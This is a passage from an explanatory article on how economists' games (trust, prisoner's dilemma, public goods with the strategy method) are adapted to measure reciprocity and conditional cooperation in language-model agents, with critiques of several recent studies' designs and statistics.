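# Measuring Reciprocity and Conditional Cooperation in AI Agents

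## What reciprocity is and the games used to measure it

Reciprocity means helping someone because they helped you, or harming them because they harmed you. It usually involves a sacrifice, as when people return a favour that nobody could have made them return, or spend money to retaliate against someone they will never meet again. Experimental economists have measured reciprocity for more than forty years, mostly by paying strangers to play short, simple games. Researchers now have large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games because people increasingly rely on these models for decisions that affect others.

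Take a small case. One AI agent starts with 10 tokens and sends 5 of them to a second agent that has none. The experimenter triples the gift on the way, so the second agent now holds 15. The second agent sends 5 back, and both end with 10. That looks like a returned favour, and it may be one. But several other explanations fit the same 5 tokens:

- The second agent may be an unconditional altruist, which would have given 5 tokens to anyone, including a partner that had sent it nothing.
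- It may dislike unequal outcomes. Before the return transfer it held 15 and its partner held 5, and a payment of 5 is exactly what evens them out.
- It may expect to meet this partner again, and be paying now for favours later.
- It may be copying. The partner's move was "5" and so was the reply. With a language model this is a live possibility, since the number was sitting in its input.
- It may have misunderstood the game, for instance by assuming that the experimenter triples the money on its way back too.

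To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change the situation and see whether the reply changes. The experimenter can remove the partner's gift, use a die roll to set the wealth gap, or rule out future meetings. One version of this approach, the triadic design, adds two control games with matched payoffs to the exchange above.

Fehr and Gächter (2000) draw much the same boundary in *Fairness and Retaliation*. They call rewarding friendly acts positive reciprocity and punishing hostile ones negative reciprocity, and they separate both from altruism, which is unconditional kindness, and from cooperation aimed at future gains. They report that economists disagree about what drives reciprocal behaviour in people. Some attribute it to a wish for equal outcomes, some to a response to the partner's intentions, some to a response to the type of person the partner seems to be, and some to bounded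 rationality, meaning that players have not worked out their best move. Dislike of inequality is therefore a source of reciprocity for some authors and an alternative to it for others. If reciprocity means a response to an act, dislike of inequality has to be an alternative, because an agent that only evens out totals would do so even if the die had created the gap.

### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that most studies use, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore earns a player more whatever the partner does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter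 and colleagues, 2022) uses a sequential version, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before making its own. A selfish second player defects either way, so selfishness can't explain why a second player would cooperate only after the first player has cooperated.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, ran with Zurich students, each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many, g, to put into a common project. Each player then earns

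20 − g + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. A token given to the project is worth 0.4 to each of the four players, including the giver, for a group total of 1.6, so a player always earns the most by giving nothing.

| What the players do | Payoff to one player | Payoff to each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | 32 |
| Nobody gives anything | 20 | 20 |
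| One player gives 0, the others 20 | 44 | 24 |
| One player gives 20, the others 0 | 8 | 28 |

Many people give more in this game when others give more, which is called conditional cooperation. The usual theories of altruism don't predict this pattern. Under the formula, contributing a token costs a player 0.6 on balance and gives the other three players 1.2 in total, whatever they contribute. On these theories, an altruist should therefore contribute the same amount however much the others give, as *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out. The same is true of someone motivated by "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving as such. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, also treats both motives as independent of what other people do.

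Dislike of inequality is harder to rule out. Everyone receives the same amount from the project, so any two players' earnings differ only by the difference in their contributions, and a player who matches the others earns the same as they do. An agent that cares only about equal payoffs will therefore give 20 when the others give 20 and nothing when they give nothing, which makes it look like a perfect reciprocator. This is why conditional cooperation, the behaviour, needs a separate name from reciprocity, the motive.

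Three two-player games help separate the motives. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. The recipient has done nothing beforehand for the first player to reciprocate, so experimenters use the amount given as a baseline for generosity (the dictator baseline).

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. Fehr and Gächter report that people reject offers below 30 percent of the sum with very high probability, in hundreds of trials and in one study with three months' income at stake. They interpret these rejections as negative reciprocity, but a responder who dislikes inequality enough would also reject an unequal split.

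The exchange of tokens in the opening case was a trust game. The sender chooses how much to send, the experimenter triples it, and the responder chooses how much to return. The responder's choice measures positive reciprocity, and the usual sign is that responders who receive more return more. According to Fehr and Gächter, 40 to 66 percent of people in one-shot games of these kinds reciprocate, and 20 to 30 percent behave completely selfishly.

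### Strategies for repeated play

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on earlier ones. The best-known rule is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. A player using grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last move after a good score (3 or 5 points) and switches after a bad one (0 or 1).

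All of these are memory-one strategies, which means they depend only on what happened in the previous round. Five numbers fully describe such a strategy. They are the probability of cooperating in the first round and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table below, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the player's own move first, so "after CD" means that the player cooperated and its partner defected. The values in the table come from *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) and *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026).

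| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat is the only conditional rule here that depends solely on the partner's last move. The others also depend on the player's own last move, which affects whether they can be called reciprocal. A win-stay, lose-shift player keeps defecting after it has exploited a cooperative partner, and it cooperates after mutual defection. Averaged evenly over the four possible outcomes of a round, it cooperates as often after the partner defected as after the partner cooperated. The strategy is therefore not reciprocal in any ordinary sense, although it is conditional and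 succeeds in some theoretical models.

### When returning a favour is an investment

Biologists and game theorists call this kind of repeated cooperation "direct reciprocity", and even a completely selfish player can practise it. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and each round is followed by another with probability δ. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 points in this round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns at least as much when δ is one half or more. Below one half, defecting earns more, and in a single round, where δ is zero, cooperating earns 2 points less than defecting.

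Economists therefore distinguish strategic reciprocity from preference-based reciprocity. Strategic reciprocity is part of a plan for later rounds and benefits the player only if play continues. In preference-based reciprocity, the partner's kindness or unkindness changes what the player wants for the partner, so it should still occur in a game they play only once. *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity* (Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter, 2011) calls the strategic kind forward-looking and the preference-based kind backward-looking.

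An experiment by Cabral and colleagues suggests that forward-looking reciprocity can explain most reciprocal behaviour. Two players face a series of random proposals, each with a payoff for both players. One payoff may be a loss, but the sum is always positive, and a proposal goes through only if both players approve it. Accepting a loss is therefore a favour to the partner. Cabral and colleagues classed 74.2 percent of their 132 subjects as strictly selfish, meaning that they did favours in the expectation of getting some back. They found altruistic or similar concerns in 19.2 percent and attention to past kindness in only 3.7 percent. The published version, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014), keeps the main conclusion but gives past kindness a subtler role.

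That is far from the 40 to 66 percent of reciprocators in Fehr and Gächter's survey, but the two results are compatible. The survey covers one-shot games, where strategic motives should be absent. In the veto game, self-interest and gratitude often lead to the same choice, and self-interest predicts the choices better. Cabral and colleagues caution that people in one-shot experiments may be following habits from ordinary life, where they deal with the same people repeatedly, even though those habits no longer benefit them. The same could be true of a language model, which has learned from text about people who mostly do meet again.

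A test for the preference therefore needs an earlier act to respond to and no later round in which a player could benefit from cooperating now. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves has no earlier act. The trust game and the sequential prisoner's dilemma meet both conditions, as does an unannounced second round between players who expected only one.

Results for language models do not fit neatly into either kind. Pal and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025, varying the stated probability that the game would end after each round from 1 to 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 gave identical answers at every probability, and Llama 3.3 70B's answers barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the first round 49 times out of 50 at the lowest probability and 10 times out of 50 at the highest. GPT-5 also became less cooperative after some outcomes as the probability rose. Both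 changes are in the direction that strategic reciprocity predicts. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among models, found that cooperation in repeated play was insensitive to the chance of further rounds.

When Pal and colleagues announced a game of exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one. The other four models cooperated, giving up 2 points with no later round in which to earn them back. Their choice would look the same whether they preferred to treat a cooperative partner well, had a fixed habit of cooperating after cooperation, or failed to notice that a partner can't retaliate after the last round.

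Experimenters who study people use quizzes to guard against misunderstanding. Fischbacher and colleagues asked their subjects ten control questions about the payoffs, and every subject answered all ten correctly. Some noise remains even then, and Baader and colleagues note that selfish players who choose with some error can produce payoff-related shifts in conditional cooperation that resemble the effects of social preferences.

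### What the "agent" is

When the subject is a language model, the experimenter supplies much of the memory and character that a human subject would already have. The experiment therefore tests the model together with its prompt, its sampling settings and any record of past play the experimenter gives it.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) use the simplest form of the arrangement in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. They gave the model the rules and the history of the game so far as text, asked for a one-token answer, and repeated this for ten rounds. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to zero. After a partner defected once, GPT-4, the strongest model they had, never cooperated with it again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. When they added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes,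 GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round three.

Pal and colleagues found the same sensitivity in later models. Adding "Be a saint" to the prompt made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally. With "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five defected after every outcome, and only GPT-5 and Llama sometimes cooperated in the opening round. The amount of history shown also matters. Claude always cooperated after mutual cooperation when it saw only the previous round, but when it saw two rounds, it defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the earlier round. Some variation remains even at low-randomness settings. At temperature zero, Gemini cooperated after mutual defection in 21 of 50 identical trials.

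An agent without any record of the past cannot reciprocate, whatever model it uses, so it is worth checking whether the agents in a published design have one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, pairs an agent with memory against a memoryless one in its condition with changing partners, and only the agent with memory could respond to what the other did.

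### Why a cooperation rate is not enough

An agent's cooperation rate is a very poor measure of reciprocity. When Pal and colleagues had their five models play each other in games of "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. An unconditional cooperator would have done the same, and because no model defected, the games did not show how any of them responds to defection. When they asked the models about each possible outcome separately, GPT-4o answered as a grim trigger player and Claude as a Forgiver, which defects after a partner exploits it but cooperates after mutual defection.

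A middling cooperation rate also doesn't show whether an agent reciprocates. Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time, an agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in about half the rounds, and so does an agent that decides by coin toss.

An agent's overall cooperation rate also depends on how often its partners cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after a partner cooperated (469 cases) and 4.5 percent of the time after a partner defected (179 cases). Together these give an overall rate of about 68 percent. If its partners had defected half the time, the same two response rates would have given about 49 percent. The model would have looked less cooperative from the overall rate alone, even though it responded to its partners in the same way.

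Splitting the cooperation rate by the partner's last move can still leave the effect of the agent's own last move mixed in. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), the agents' choices depended more on their own last move than on the partner's. An agent that mostly repeats itself, playing a partner that does the same, will often cooperate after the partner cooperates and defect after the partner defects, with little or no reciprocity involved. The experimenter needs to know how the agent would respond in every situation, including those that never arise with its actual partners.

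## Eliciting a schedule of conditional contributions

The most direct way to find out how an agent would respond in every situation is to ask it in advance. Economists call this the strategy method, after a 1967 paper by Reinhard Selten. In a public goods game, it yields a conditional contribution schedule, a list of what a player would give at each possible level of the others' contributions. Fischbacher and colleagues designed the best-known version for their 2001 experiment with 44 students. It also works with language models, but several details that hardly matter with people become very important.

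### The procedure with people

The students played the four-player game described earlier. Once they had passed the control questions, the experiment ran as follows.

1. Each student makes an unconditional contribution, a single decision about how many tokens to put into the project. Nobody knows yet what the others will do.
2. A new screen shows the contribution table. It has 21 rows, one for each average that the other three members could give, from 0 to 20 tokens after rounding. The student enters a contribution in every row, with no time limit.
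3. When everyone has finished, one participant throws a four-sided die. In each group, the table counts for the member whose number comes up, and the unconditional contributions count for the other three.
4. The experimenters average those three contributions, find the matching row in the fourth member's table, and use the entry there as the fourth member's contribution.

Suppose the four unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, and the die selects the player who gave 10. The other three gave 6 on average. If the selected player's table has a 5 in the row for 6, that player contributes 5 instead of 10. The project then holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each member, so the players who contributed 4, 6, 8 and 5 earn 25.2, 23.2, 21.2 and 24.2, respectively.

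Each student's table had a one in four chance of counting, and the student couldn't know which row would be used, so a careless entry in any row could cost them money. The students earned 27.6 Swiss francs on average, about $21 at the time.

### Why one round and a binding table

*The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) formally describes the procedure as equivalent to a game with two stages. Three players choose at the same time. The fourth learns their rounded average and then chooses, and the game ends. Nobody can respond to the fourth player's choice, and the other three never see the fourth player's table, so the table can't work as a promise or a threat. A selfish player should enter 0 in all 21 rows. In a repeated game, the same player might enter contributions that rise with the others' average in order to earn more in later rounds.

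The table also removes the effect of a player's expectations about the others. An unconditional contribution of 3 tokens could come from a player who is willing to match the others but expects little from them, or from one who expects a lot and gives little anyway. Each row of the table specifies the others' contribution, so the player doesn't have to guess it.

Even a selfish player may make an unconditional contribution, hoping to draw a larger one from the fourth member. Fischbacher and colleagues mention this possibility, though at their payoffs it would be profitable only if the fourth member responded steeply. If the fourth member matches the average one for one, an extra token raises the average by a third of a token and the project total by four thirds, which returns about 0.53 tokens to the giver.

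The responses in the table can still reflect any preference that depends on what others gave, as well as confusion and habit. Fallucchi and colleagues take seriously the possibility that people who match others' contributions one for one have misunderstood the payoffs, or are applying an everyday rule ("do as the others do") that does not fit the game.

### Putting the table to a language model

The die throw exists so that each person can supply both kinds of decision. With a model, an experimenter can simply run more copies, have three of them make unconditional contributions, and treat a fourth as the last mover. A prompt for one row might then read:

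> You and three other participants each have 20 tokens. Each of you decides how many to put into a project and keeps the rest. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four participants. This happens once, and you will not meet the others again. The other three choose first. If they put in 12 tokens each on average, how many will you put in? Your answer will take effect if their average turns out to be 12. Reply with a whole number from 0 to 20.

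Group size probably matters little. Li and Noussair (2025), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, used the strategy method with people and found a consistent share of conditional cooperators across group sizes. Groups of four have the advantage of matching the human data.

**One table or 21 calls.** The prompt above covers a single row, so a full schedule takes 21 fresh calls. The experimenter can instead show the model the whole table and have it fill in every row in one reply, which is closer to what the students did. But a language model sees its earlier entries as it writes each new one, so after 0, 1, 2, 3 it tends to write 4 because that continues the pattern. The full table also makes it obvious that the experimenter is interested in how the answers change from row to row.

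Fresh calls avoid both problems, but the experimenter can no longer tell which answers belong together. Suppose a model matches the others exactly on half its runs and gives nothing on the other half. Its row averages are then the same as those of a model that always gives half of what the others give. Fresh calls are still the better main measure, because an agent in actual use meets one situation at a time. The experimenter should record the spread of answers in each row as well as the average, and collect a batch of full tables for comparison. If the two methods disagree, the smooth line in the full table is probably a product of the format.

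Row order matters only when the model sees several rows at once. Ascending order encourages the model to count upward, so the rows should be reshuffled for each run. A model that copies the number in the prompt would produce the same diagonal even if each row were sent in a fresh call, so copying needs separate controls.

If a model's answers to one row of the schedule vary with a standard deviation of 4 tokens, 20 answers give an average with a standard error of about 0.9 tokens. That is enough for a straight-line summary, but too few to distinguish a model that always gives 8 tokens from one that gives 0 or 16 at random, unless the experimenter looks at the individual answers. Fifty or a hundred answers per row would be safer. At temperature zero, repeated calls mostly return the same answer and add little. At higher temperatures, they measure how random the model's output is, which is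 different from variation between people, so twenty runs of one model are not equivalent to twenty subjects.

The prompt should avoid words such as "cooperate", "free-ride" and "public good". In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), the system prompt for the basic game includes the phrase "standard public-goods experiment", which could lead a model to recall what textbooks say about such experiments. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared neutral, cooperative and competitive descriptions of one game and found no overall effect on opening contributions. However, smaller models gave more under the competitive description than under the cooperative one, while larger models gave less.

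Worked examples carry a similar risk. The public goods prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) includes one in which the player contributes $12, and then lists all 21 permitted answers. Such an example helps with the arithmetic, but it also shows the model a particular contribution just before it chooses. Experimenters who use examples should vary the numbers in them from run to run.

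The control questions that test comprehension are easy to adapt to AI agents. The model can be asked what a player earns by giving nothing while the others each give 20 (44), which contribution earns the player the most (0), and which earns the group the most (20). These questions belong in separate calls from the contribution task, with the same model and settings, because a model that has just written that 0 earns the player the most may choose 0 for that reason.

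A model that passes the quiz still needs further checks. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which players may lose their savings if a shared pool misses its target. When the scripted moves of the other players made any contribution a loss, none of the tested models took the best option of contributing nothing, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Neither caution nor concern for the group can explain those late contributions, because they could not help anyone.

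Fallucchi and colleagues devised a more demanding check, which is to change the payoffs and see whether the schedule changes sensibly. In one of their games, a player who keeps k tokens earns 1.18k − 0.03k² from them, plus the usual 0.4 for every token in the project. The player now earns the most by contributing 7, whatever the others do, and giving less leaves everyone worse off, including the player. Most people who matched one for one in the original game did not match contributions below 7 in this one, so they had understood the payoffs. A model that still enters 3 in the row for 3 is matching numbers without regard to their effect on payoffs.

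### What can count as an incentive

The students played for money, but a model playing for "tokens" gets nothing, so its table may measure only what it would write about such a game. Fischbacher and colleagues (2001) also had the students fill in a purely hypothetical table after the real one, and the results were almost identical. This is only mildly reassuring, because the students may have repeated the answers they had just given.

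Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that a number in a prompt is a stake only if it persists and limits what the agent can do later. To test a version of this idea, they had groups of four agents draw materials from a shared stock for eight periods. In one condition, the materials had no further use. In another, each agent added them to its own reserve, paid 20 units a period in running costs, and left the game permanently if the reserve ran out. Afterwards, each agent filled in a table showing how much it would withdraw at each level of the others' average withdrawal.

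In the rows where others took little, Llama 4 Maverick withdrew about 12 units less in the reserve condition, and Amazon's Nova Pro about 9 less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave much the same answers in both conditions. So consequences inside the game can change some models' schedules, though Downes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having something at stake from that of adding a running balance and new arithmetic to the prompt.

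Persistent stakes also conflict with the reason for playing one round. The 2001 design excludes concern for the future, but an agent that must survive until the next period has a future to protect. A compromise is to play once and pay the agent in something it can use in a separate task with entirely different partners. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) has two candidates for this payment, credits and access to preferred tasks. Models in its fictitious environment earn credits that cover the upkeep of their own instance, and they will pay to be given some kinds of task. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that experimenters can make the stakes for AI agents mirror those of real environments. For instance, an agent that buys computing time for a company could play for computing time.

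None of this shows that a model wants the payment. An experimenter can at least make the prompt true by running the other three agents, computing their average contribution and making the contribution the model listed for that average. "Incentive" then means that the choice has the effects the prompt describes, and the result measures how the model acts on stated consequences.

### Intercept and slope

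A schedule of 21 numbers is awkward to compare across models, so researchers often fit a straight line to it:

g(x) = a + b·x

Here x is the others' average contribution and g(x) is what the agent gives in response. Ordinary least squares chooses the line with the smallest squared errors. Its slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(g − ḡ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

and its intercept is a = ḡ − b·x̄, where x̄ and ḡ are the averages of x and g. With all 21 rows, x̄ is 10 and the denominator is 770.

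The slope b is how many tokens the agent adds to its contribution when the others' average contribution rises by one token. The intercept a is the contribution the line predicts when the others give nothing. Some artificial schedules show what the two numbers do and don't measure.

| Schedule | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 0 in every row | 0 | 0 |
| Gives 10 in every row | 10 | 0 |
| Matches the others exactly | 0 | 1 |
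| Gives half of what the others give | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gives 20 minus the others' average | 20 | −1 |
| Matches up to 10, then falls back to 0 at 20 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Gives 0 below an average of 10, and 20 from there on | −3.8 | 1.43 |

The first five schedules are straight lines, so the intercept and slope describe them completely. A textbook altruist, who gives the same amount whatever others do, has a positive intercept and a slope of zero. The two numbers misdescribe the last two schedules. The hump-shaped schedule has a slope of zero even though its contributions vary strongly with what others give, and an intercept of 4.8 even though its contribution is zero when others give nothing. The step schedule has a negative intercept, which is an impossible contribution. Such cases do occur in practice, as six of the 44 students submitted hump-shaped schedules. A report should therefore include the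 actual contribution when others give nothing and a plot of the full schedule.

Even when the line fits well, the intercept and slope each have more than one interpretation. A positive intercept could equally reflect generosity or a habit of contributing like the one in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. A positive slope can be evidence of conditionally cooperative behaviour, but it doesn't establish the motive, and in some games a purely selfish agent would produce one too. Fallucchi and colleagues include a game in which the selfish optimum rises from 4 tokens when the others give nothing to 11 when they give 20, a slope of about 0.35. In that game, the relevant measure is how far the agent's schedule departs from the selfish one.

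The units of x can also mislead. In a group of four, the same behaviour gives a slope one third as large if x is the others' total contribution instead of their average.

### Schedules from language models

Teo's single-author working draft from June 2026 applies the strategy method to Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024. Teo used fresh prompts and varied the others' contribution from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, with twenty repetitions at each level and five temperatures. The slopes are below, with standard errors in brackets and model sizes in billions of parameters.

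| Temperature | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 (0.07) | 0.31 (0.17) | 0.55 (0.15) |
| 0.5 | 0.23 (0.07) | 0.34 (0.18) | 0.70 (0.07) |
| 0.7 | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.27 (0.17) | 0.57 (0.09) |
| 1.0 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.25 (0.16) | 0.49 (0.08) |
| 1.3 | 0.14 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.17) | 0.47 (0.08) |

The slope rises with size at every temperature, and Teo concludes that larger models respond more strongly to what others do. The evidence for a difference between the smallest and largest models is strong, but the evidence from the middle column is much weaker. None of the 7B slopes is two standard errors from zero, and none differs clearly from the slopes on either side at the same temperature.

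Those standard errors are oddly large, because with 220 independent answers between 0 and 20, the ordinary standard error of the slope could not exceed about 0.11. Teo probably fitted the line to the eleven row averages. If so, the 7B averages typically lie 3 or 4 tokens from the line, and a straight line of any slope would describe that model poorly.

Teo compares the 32B model with a human range of slopes, 0.5 to 0.7, and attributes that range to Fischbacher and colleagues. Their 2001 paper classifies subjects by the shape of their schedules and reports no fitted slopes, so the claim that the 32B model falls in the human range needs another source. Teo also reports no intercepts, so a model with a slope of 0.55 could give either nothing or 8 when others give nothing.

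The prompt is a bigger problem. Teo told the models that they were in a ten-round decision task with the same four participants throughout, and that everyone would see the contributions after each round. Teo then asked them to suppose that the other three each contributed a given number of tokens "this round". This is a strategy-method question about one round of a repeated game, so a selfish player could sensibly answer with a rising schedule to encourage generous partners to keep contributing. Teo's results suggest that such details affect the largest model, which contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in repeated play with no fixed end than in a game of known length. The slopes therefore mix strategic motives with whatever preference the models have. Repeating the study with a prompt that describes a single anonymous encounter would be cheap and informative.

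As of October 2026, there seems to be no published contribution schedule from a frontier model in a one-shot public goods game. Recent one-shot studies mostly measure only the unconditional contribution. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model divide $20 between itself and a public account, and *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses a game in which the group must reach a threshold of 60 tokens. Neither prompt includes how much the other players contribute.

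The closest thing to a schedule of conditional contributions is the withdrawal table of Downes and colleagues, but it is a poor substitute. The agents had already played eight periods when they filled it in. Because of how the experimenters set up the stock, one agent's withdrawals never affected what another received, so there was no dilemma to respond to. The number of calls in the study also implies that each agent completed its ten-row table in a single reply, which may have made the answers artificially smooth.

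The main pattern in Downes and colleagues' results is also open to a different reading. In most conditions, over 90 percent of the agents took less when others took more. Leaving materials in the stock is equivalent to contributing, so these agents contributed more when others contributed less, which is the opposite of conditional cooperation and closer to the schedule that gives 20 minus the others' average. Downes and colleagues treat the pattern as the counterpart of conditional cooperation because they consider restraint in the face of exploitation cooperative.

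According to *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas*, recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning enabled. If they also defect in the row of a one-shot table where everyone else gives 20, their schedules will be zero in every row. The same models might still cooperate conditionally in a repeated game, for strategic reasons that the one-shot table is designed to exclude.

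## Checking the schedule against live play

Most of the situations in a contribution schedule never happen, so researchers need to check an agent's answers against what it does when one arises. In the alternative procedure, which economists call direct response, the player learns what the others have done and then makes a single decision.

Direct response yields very little data about rare situations. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game that 66 pairs played, in which only five first movers left the second mover with a decision. The strategy method produced 66 answers from second movers, while direct response would have produced five.

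### How far the two methods agree in people

Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a clear difference, and nine had mixed results. This count is only a rough guide, because a study with too few subjects can miss a real difference. The studies that showed no difference include a public goods game with the 21-row table, in which average contributions were almost identical under the two methods.

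Punishment is the main exception. Five of the studies measured how often or how heavily people punished a partner or rejected an offer, and all five found more punishment or rejection under direct response. The figures below come from four of these studies.

| Response | Strategy method | Direct response |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing an unfavourable choice after a deceptive message | 28% | 56% |
| Punishing an unfavourable choice after an honest message | 12% | 27% |
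| Punishing a selfish move when punishment is cheap | 0% | 42% |
| Rejecting an unequal offer in a small ultimatum game | 30% | 44% |
| Rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10 | 61% | 100% |

In the fifth study, cooperators sanctioned defectors nearly twice as heavily under direct response. If the direction of each result were a coin toss, all five would point this way one time in 32. That is suggestive, but five studies are few, and the difference in the small ultimatum game was not statistically significant.

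Brandts and Charness found no clear sign that the methods diverge more in emotional games generally, although the usual explanation for the divergence is that a real insult makes people angry and an imagined one doesn't. The number of questions seems to matter more. All four clear differences came from the 13 comparisons in which subjects answered for at most two situations. The 16 comparisons with three or more situations showed none, which is mildly reassuring about a 21-row table.

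Results for positive reciprocity are less consistent. In a simple trust game by Casari and Cason, responders returned 12.6 units on average under direct response and 7.4 under the strategy method. Solnick found almost no difference in another trust game (29.6 and 30.8 percent returned).

Brandts and Charness know of no case in which an effect appeared under the strategy method but not under direct response. So if an agent's schedule changes when the experimenter changes the game, its live play would probably change too. A schedule that shows no retaliation is much weaker evidence that the agent won't retaliate in live play.

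### From a schedule to a prediction

In an ordinary public goods game, everyone chooses at once, so a player has to guess what the others will contribute before it can apply its contribution table. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, therefore collected these guesses as well. Their 140 students filled in the table and also played ten live rounds, with the groups reshuffled every round. About half filled in the table first and the rest played the live rounds first, but the order didn't affect their table entries. In each live round, the students also estimated the others' average contribution and earned a little extra if they were close.

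A player's predicted contribution is their table entry for the amount they expect the others to give. Someone who expects the others to give 10, and who wrote 5 in the row for 10, should give 5. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) call this way of explaining cooperation by attitudes and beliefs the ABC approach in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*.

The predictions were informative but too low. Across all rounds, the best-fitting equation was

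contribution = −0.473 + 0.242 × (table entry) + 0.666 × (belief).

If the schedules had predicted perfectly, the table entry would have had a weight of 1 and the belief a weight of 0. Instead, the students gave between their table entry and the full amount they expected from others. Since most people's schedules lie below a full match, the students were more cooperative in live play than their schedules predicted.

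Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some players cooperated in the hope of raising what others would expect and give later. Some students probably also filled in their tables carelessly, because the weight on the table entry rises to 0.443 when the 10 percent whose schedules fitted no recognised type are excluded. It was higher still in the last five rounds, at 0.614. Some students may also have decided what to give first and then reported a belief that justified it, which would inflate the weight on beliefs.

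For example, suppose four identical players all have the average schedule from this experiment, 0.956 + 0.425 × (others' average), and each expects the others to give 10 tokens. The table entry is 0.956 + 4.25, or about 5.2. Putting 5.2 and 10 into the equation above gives an expected live contribution of 7.4.

Each player now sees the others give 7.4 instead of the 10 they expected. According to Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates, the next belief is 0.415 times what the others just gave, plus 0.569 times the old belief, plus 0.118. That makes the next belief 8.9. Repeating the same steps gives the later rounds.

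| Round | Belief about the others | Table entry | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

Contributions fall although nobody in the group is a free rider. Each player gives a little less than it expects from the others, sees them do the same, and lowers its expectations. Fischbacher and Gächter simulated this process in their sessions using the students' actual schedules, and the simulation closely reproduced the observed decline. Contributions stayed level when they replaced the schedules with perfect matching of others' contributions.

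*The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia, 2012) later compared the two methods in the same people. Those whose schedules marked them as conditional cooperators also cooperated conditionally under direct response, while those marked as free riders gave systematically less than everyone else. Behaviour was most consistent in a one-shot game and late in a repeated one, with most inconsistencies in the early rounds. For people, a schedule is therefore a good guide to who will cooperate conditionally, but less so to exactly how much they will give.

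### What changes for a language model

A person who has just been cheated is in a different state from one who is imagining it. For a language model, the two situations may differ only by a few words in the prompt, such as "Suppose the others put in 12 tokens each" instead of "The others put in 12 tokens each." The model's weights don't change during a game, so all its information about the current game is in its input.

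The context in live play is also usually longer than in a hypothetical question, because it contains the earlier rounds, and it may include the model's own earlier reasoning. A model that has written three paragraphs about a partner's betrayal may well retaliate more than one that has read a one-line summary, which would resemble the effect of anger in people. Experimenters can add or delete those paragraphs, which they can't do with a person's memories.

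A clean test holds the history fixed and changes only whether the prompt presents it as real.

1. Run live one-shot games in which three copies of the model contribute first and a fourth learns their average before choosing. Save the complete input to the fourth copy.
2. Make a twin of each saved input, changing only the sentence that introduces the others' choice. One version might read "The other three have chosen, and they put in 12 tokens each on average." Its twin would read "Suppose the other three have chosen, and they put in 12 tokens each on average." Both end with the same question.
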